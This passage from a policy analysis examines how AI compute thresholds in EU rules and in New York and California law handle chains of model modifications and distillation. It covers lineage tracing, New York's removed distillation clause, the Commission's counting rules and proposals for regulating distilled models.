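Rules that add up compute across successive modifications depend on records of each step, and nobody has a general duty to pass these records along. EU providers must at least record their training compute for the authorities, but modifiers below the one-third threshold have no provider duties, so they might not record theirs. Orrick points out that they also have no duty to tell the original provider what they changed.

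New York's disclosure statements help only slightly in tracing chains of developers. A large frontier developer has to renew its statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, so the state should learn about a sale. The required contents are mainly names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the new office could also ask for training compute. But downloading open weights transfers no ownership, so most chains would not appear in these filings.

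Open models have a rough public record of their lineage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used it to map family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of the eighteen that came directly from IBM's model, thirteen were quantised copies, which involve little or no further training, and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

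Chains of several generations therefore exist, but the trees don't show how much compute each step took. Many steps probably took very little. The standard information Laufer and colleagues describe includes a model's parent, licence, language and number of downloads, but not its training compute. A developer could put that figure in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. But only 67 percent of the models had a card, and half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words. Cards also tend to become shorter and more standardised further down a family tree, where a regulator would need them most.

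Even the records of which model came from which are often incomplete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* describes models whose stated parent is only a generic name or a folder on someone's computer. For merged models, the study keeps only one parent to avoid counting the same model several times. A regulator who did the same would miss the compute that went into the other parents. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined 143 models descended from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and put those with missing or incomplete ancestry in a residual category with unmodified base models.

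Companies may also get a model from someone other than its developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, found that intermediaries who make large models easier to run have become important, while transparency has declined. A company that downloads an intermediary's version is one step further from whoever knows the original compute figures.

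Researchers are developing ways to recover a model's ancestry from the model itself. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tested one method on descendants of Llama and Qwen, partly by comparing their answers to 300 prompts. Only a merged version of one Llama descendant was public, so the researchers had to treat it as the derived model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to work out the whole family tree, but it assumes that no intermediate model is missing. A company could hide a step by keeping the intermediate model private. Even a perfect tree would show only which model came from which, not how many operations lay between them.

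### Proposals for adding up the steps

The simplest proposal is to add up the compute each company uses for its own modifications, which needs no information from anyone else. Pistillo and Villalobos would do this for their 15 percent line, counting fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate" as a share of the initial training compute. A developer that fine-tunes its model four times, using 4 percent each time, would cross the line the fourth time. Their example involves a single developer, and they don't say whether another company's earlier fine-tuning would count.

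The consultation draft went further by adding the base model's compute to the modifier's. This sum rule would have covered the sixth company in the chain that starts at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, provided that the company knew the earlier total or the Commission could expect it to. The seventh and eighth companies would then have exceeded the draft's fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for modifying a model with systemic risk.

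An industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, had asked the Commission to drop the sum rule. It argued that modifiers may be unable to find out the base model's compute, which developers often regard as highly sensitive, and that a small company could become the provider of a model with systemic risk by making a trivial change to one just below 10^25. It also warned that companies might avoid even minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold.

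The difficulty of tracing a model's history is a strong objection to adding up different companies' modifications, but a weaker one to judging each company only on its own. A modifier may know how much compute the original model took but nothing about later changes. Since the latest version took at least as much compute as the original, a modification that uses less than a third of the original's compute also uses less than a third of the latest version's. The modifier needs the missing figures only if its own work is larger than that, and a company training at that scale has the resources to ask for them. This shortcut doesn't work if the rule also counts other companies' earlier modifications. The draft's exception for modifiers who couldn't know the total would protect honest small companies, but it would also give others a reason not to find out.

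A minimum size for each company's own contribution would protect companies that make only trivial changes. For example, the law could add up everyone's steps but hold a company responsible only if it had itself added at least 10 percent. Hobbyists and most businesses would then not be responsible, whatever their model's history. A chain of companies could still avoid responsibility if each added just under 10 percent, but it would take about 24 companies instead of eight to multiply the compute tenfold.

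Providers could use licences to obtain some of the missing information. Orrick suggests that they require customers to report modifications, keep adequate documents and allow audits. This is practical for a company with a few large customers. Providers of open models would risk losing the AI Act's open-source exemptions, which depend on a licence that lets people modify the model freely. The Commission accepts only limited restrictions for safety. Later developers might also drop such clauses. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from a parent model to the models derived from it, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms.

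Attaching one number to the weights would take less work. Each developer would take the total published with the model it received, add its own operations and publish the result. If every step's figure is within the Commission's 30 percent margin, so is their sum, so estimates would not become less reliable as the chain grew. The next company would learn what it needed without seeing anyone's data or methods. But the first developer would have to publish a figure that many developers prefer to keep secret, and if one company left the number out, everyone after it would lack a complete total.

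## Distillation: training a model on another model's outputs

A developer can attach a running total of training operations to a model's weights, but the next developer receives that total only if it receives the weights. In distillation it often doesn't, because training a student model requires only the teacher model's outputs, which a company can collect by querying the teacher through a customer account. The student's own training total may then be tiny, even if training the teacher took more than 10^26 operations.

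### What passes from teacher to student

In the simplest method, a developer writes a large set of prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to predict the answers token by token. At each point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a developer with fuller access to the teacher can train the student to match all of these probabilities instead of predicting only the token the teacher produced. Either way, the student learns from a cleaned-up version of what the teacher learned from an enormous amount of raw text.

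The teacher's training happens once and can benefit any number of students. Pistillo and Villalobos borrow a way of measuring that benefit from Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI. They compare "adjusted compute" (A), the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch, with the compute the developer actually used to train the student (C). If a student took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and performs like a model trained from scratch with 10^25 FLOP, A/C is 2.5. Legal thresholds apply to C, although A is a better guide to what the model can do.

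### How much compute distillation saves

Estimates of the saving vary widely. Pistillo and Villalobos plot data from one set of experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, which makes A/C 2.5, but for their policy proposals they assume a saving of up to tenfold. They point to Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute, and to MiniMA, which was distilled from a Llama model with a fiftieth of the compute.

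The larger figures compare a student with its teacher. They show how little compute a student can need, but not that it equals the teacher, or how much compute the same ability would have taken without a teacher. The 60 percent figure directly compares training with and without a teacher, so it is the better evidence, though it comes from a single set of experiments. All these results date from before 2025, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure savings.

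Two related techniques suggest the limits of these savings. In "kickstarting", a model learns a task by reinforcement learning with help from models that have already mastered it. One kickstarted model matched a model trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, and eventually outperformed it by 42 percent. In "reincarnation", developers reuse earlier reinforcement learning to train a new model. The savings were a factor of 10 to 15 when the new model only had to match the old one, but two to five when it had to do better. If distillation behaves similarly, it helps companies catch up more than it helps the leaders advance. A compute threshold would then still cover the most advanced models but miss many of those just behind them.

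### The distillation clause in New York's original act

New York's lawmakers included distillation in their definition of a frontier model and later removed it. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), which Governor Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, counted a model as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. It also counted a model that a developer distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

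The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model (the teacher), or its output, to train a smaller one (the student) with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition had several gaps. Supervised learning means learning from examples of correct answers, so a developer whose teacher only graded the student's own attempts could argue that the clause did not apply. The definition also excluded students as large as their teachers, and the act gave no measure of similar capabilities. The teacher had to qualify through its own training compute, so a model distilled from another distilled model was not a frontier model.

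The $5 million covered only the student's final training run, valued at market prices for cloud computing. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter student on 17 trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens would cost about $34,000.

The act's duties also applied only to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The distillation clause therefore most affected the leading laboratories' own smaller models. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), a policy newsletter, gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of cheaper models made by distillation.

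The clause would have affected rivals much less. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training its model on ChatGPT's outputs, as MultiState notes. DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If the accusation is true of V3, that cost is just above the minimum for a distilled model, but DeepSeek would have needed about 18 runs of that size to become a large developer. The teacher model would probably not have qualified either, since Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024, when DeepSeek released V3.

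The original act also required a large developer to describe how it tested whether others could use its model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Because distilled models could be frontier models, this testing had to consider distillation with the developer's model as the teacher.

### How New York removed it

The distillation clause changed once before it disappeared. The March 2025 draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a distilled model as a frontier model however little it cost. The $5 million figure was instead in the definition of a large developer, which had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than that. Lawmakers moved the figure into the distillation clause before passing the bill in June, so that a large developer would not have duties for every cheap distilled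 model it made.

In December, Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with language taken almost word for word from California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, reported that this version left out the distillation clause, which was meant to ensure that New York's rules covered companies like DeepSeek. "They just let China off the hook," one of her sources said. The source probably overstated what the clause would have achieved, given the $100 million condition.

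Hochul does not seem to have said why she removed this clause specifically. In her signing memorandum, which DWT quotes, she objected that the act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The clause's undefined phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" would fit that complaint, but the simplest explanation is that the clause disappeared along with the rest of the old text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a compromise in which the bill's sponsor kept several of its original provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but the distillation clause was not among them.

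On paper, the clause was in force for eight days. The original act took effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, according to both Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* and the law firm Alston & Bird. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27. The New York State Senate's amending bill immediately moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. The old article is repealed and the new one takes effect on that same day, so the old clause won't come back into force.

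Many summaries still describe the earlier text. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, includes the distillation clause because the paper was written in December 2025, before the amendments were public. Cooley correctly reports the removal, but its account of the original act mixes in the March 2025 draft. In the act Hochul signed, the $5 million minimum applied only to distilled models, and large developers only had to exceed $100 million in total compute costs. A summary that lists knowledge distillation or a $100 million compute cost as part of the current law is out of date.

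### What remains in state law

California's SB 53 does not mention distillation. The October 2025 edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows New York's old distillation clause next to California's definitions, which have no equivalent. New York's amended act no longer has such a clause either.

Both laws count modifications that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Distillation fits this wording poorly, because it doesn't change the teacher, and a student that starts from random parameters has no preceding model. A regulator could still argue that distillation counts, and could cite New York's old clause, which included the phrase "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model". But the argument is especially weak in New York, where a court would probably treat the removal of that clause as deliberate.

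The security rules in New York's amended act also fit distillation poorly. Large frontier developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but a rival can distil a model without access to its weights. Under the original act, "unauthorized use of a frontier model" was a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. This might sometimes have covered a rival that collected outputs in bulk against the developer's terms. The amended act drops that category, so the developer would have to report the copying only if it led to one of the listed incidents, such as a catastrophic harm.

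### The European count

Under the European Commission's counting rules, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's cumulative or narrow total, even if the teacher is an earlier version of the student. The compute used to generate any private data with the teacher counts toward the cumulative total, but probably not toward the narrow one.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter student trains on all of them once. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on one takes about six.

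| Work | FLOP | Narrow total | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 2.4 × 10^25 | Does not count | Does not count |
| Writing the student's data | 4 × 10^23 | Probably does not count | Counts |
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | Counts | Counts |
| Student's total | | 4.8 × 10^22 | 4.5 × 10^23 |

The narrow total is less than half of 10^23, so by this measure the student is not a general-purpose model. The 10^23 figure is only indicative, however, so a versatile student might still count as one. The cumulative total is more than four times 10^23, but providers compare it only with 10^25, which is far higher. If the teacher's training counted, the total would be about 2.4 × 10^25, and the Act would presume systemic risk.

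Counting the teacher's writing captures more of the benefit than one might expect. Let T be the teacher's active parameters, S the student's parameters and D the number of tokens. If the student uses every token once, the cumulative total is D × (2T + 6S). Dividing by the student's own training, 6SD, gives:

1 + T/(3S)

In this case, the result is about 9.3, so the cumulative total is more than nine times the compute used to train the student. Unless distillation reduces training compute by more than that factor, the total overstates the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch. With a 60 percent saving, training from scratch would have taken only 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the teacher were three times the student's size, the factor would be two, and with a tenfold saving the total would be only a fifth of the compute needed from scratch. The Commission's method therefore works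 best when the teacher is much larger than the student.

Discarded data can also reverse the result. If the developer kept only one token in 25, the teacher would have to generate 25 trillion tokens, which takes 10^25 FLOP. Adding the compute from the student's own training would put the student just above the threshold for systemic risk, but it would still be below the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission does not explain what happens in that case. Since only a general-purpose model can be a model with systemic risk, the provider would have a good argument that neither set of duties applies, provided the student is narrow.

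The cumulative total is harder to calculate when the teacher belongs to someone else, because a company that buys answers from a closed model usually doesn't know how many active parameters the model has. Generating 1 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP if the teacher has 100 billion active parameters and 8 × 10^23 FLOP if it has 400 billion. An estimate that was wrong by that much would exceed the Commission's 30 percent margin of error.

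The annex also doesn't mention training a student model on a teacher's next-token probabilities for existing text. The teacher only processes the text, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, the same as generating it. This compute contributes to the student's capabilities, so under the Commission's general rule it should count toward the cumulative total.

### Whether a student is a modified teacher

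The one-third criterion would apply to a student trained from scratch only if the student counted as a modified version of its teacher. The two share no weights, so the main argument for calling the student a modification is that it may answer as the teacher would and could not exist in the same form without the teacher.

Treating the student as a modification of the teacher would have perverse consequences, however. In the worked case, the student's cumulative total is about 2 percent of the teacher's training compute, far below the one-third threshold, so the company that made it would have no duties as its provider. The only risk assessment relevant to the student would come from the teacher's developer, which might never have heard of the student. If the student is a new model, its maker is the provider, as long as the student is general-purpose and its maker puts it on the EU market.

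The Commission's counting rules support treating such a student as a new model. A developer that reuses a model's weights must add the compute that produced them, but one that reuses only a teacher's outputs leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

Many students start from another company's open model instead of random parameters. Such a student is a modification of that open model, whichever model was its teacher. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter student starts from a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on the teacher's trillion tokens adds 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 7 percent of the base model's training compute. Including the compute the teacher used to generate those tokens would raise the share to 62 percent. Because the base model poses no systemic risk, the Commission uses the narrow total, which excludes the teacher's compute, and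 the modifier stays below one third.

### Covering every student, or lowering the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two possible rules. The first would cover every model distilled from a teacher above the threshold, however little compute the student used. The second would set a lower threshold for distilled models, dividing the usual one by the factor by which distillation reduces compute. With a tenfold reduction, the thresholds for distilled models would be 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

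The table applies these rules and New York's original clause to four students under a 10^26 threshold. It assumes each student is a smaller foundation model with abilities similar to its teacher's, and uses Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

| Teacher's operations | Student's operations | Current state laws | New York's original clause | Teacher rule | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^22 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
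| 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The teacher rule is based on the source of the student's abilities, but it has no lower limit. A business that trained a small assistant on a frontier model's answers to a few thousand customer questions would have a covered model. The rule also misses a strong student whose teacher was slightly below the threshold.

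A lower threshold avoids both problems, and a regulator would have to establish only that the developer used a teacher, not which one. But the threshold depends on a single figure for the saving. With the 2.5-fold saving from the more direct evidence, the American threshold would be 4 × 10^25 instead of 10^25. The threshold would also drop suddenly as soon as a developer used any teacher-written data. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, almost all of them on ordinary text, could make the law apply to the model by adding a small batch of another model's answers. Lawmakers would therefore need to set a minimum share of teacher-written data.

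Pistillo and Villalobos argue that enforcement would be manageable because, at the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had developed models using more than 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 had developed models using more than 10^24. Those figures support a lower threshold but not the teacher rule, because that rule would cover student models of any size. They also concede that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow quickly; a team of six, for example, developed Orca.

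The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would adopt neither rule. Its definition of a frontier model closely follows California's and has no distillation clause. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to set a lower threshold for distilled models.

### A teacher that the developer never releases

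A company could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it internal, and sell only a student below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" teacher, and note that whether this works depends on whether regulators check for unreleased models.

In California and New York, the laboratory would still be a frontier developer, because that status depends on training a model, not releasing it. If it were a large frontier developer, its framework and its confidential summaries to the state would cover risks from using the teacher internally. But it would owe no transparency report on the teacher, which it never made available to others, or on the student, which the public can use but which is not a frontier model. New York's original clause would have covered the student if it cost more than $5 million, whether or not the teacher was ever released.

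EU law is less certain. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". It could argue that using a teacher to train the student behind a product meets this test. The developer would reply that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and that the teacher has no further role once the student is finished. That reply is fairly strong if the teacher only wrote the training data, but much weaker if it keeps producing data for regular updates of the student.

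### Proving that distillation took place

Any special rule for distilled models requires evidence of how a developer obtained its training data. Comparing weights can show that one model descends from another, but a student trained from scratch has none of its teacher's weights. Similar answers are weaker evidence of distillation, because two models may have learned from the same books and websites, or from AI-written text that other people posted online.

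The best evidence of distillation is likely to be in business records, such as the student developer's list of training data and the teacher developer's logs of what each customer requested. A developer that distils its own model has both. A company that distils a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms has a reason to hide the source, and the rival has a commercial reason to accuse it. A regulator would need the power to examine both companies' records, which may be in different countries.

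A narrower teacher rule would reduce the burden of proof. Lawmakers could limit it to developers that knowingly use a large amount of a covered model's private output, and set a minimum for the student's own training, as New York did. This would exempt small businesses, as well as developers that collect AI-written text by accident. A requirement that the two models have similar capabilities would be the hardest condition to apply, because a regulator would have to test both models, and the teacher might be secret.

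The European Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP based on the model's capabilities or impact. To designate a distilled model, it would need evidence of what the student can do, but it would not need to identify the teacher. California and New York have no comparable power over a model below 10^26 operations.
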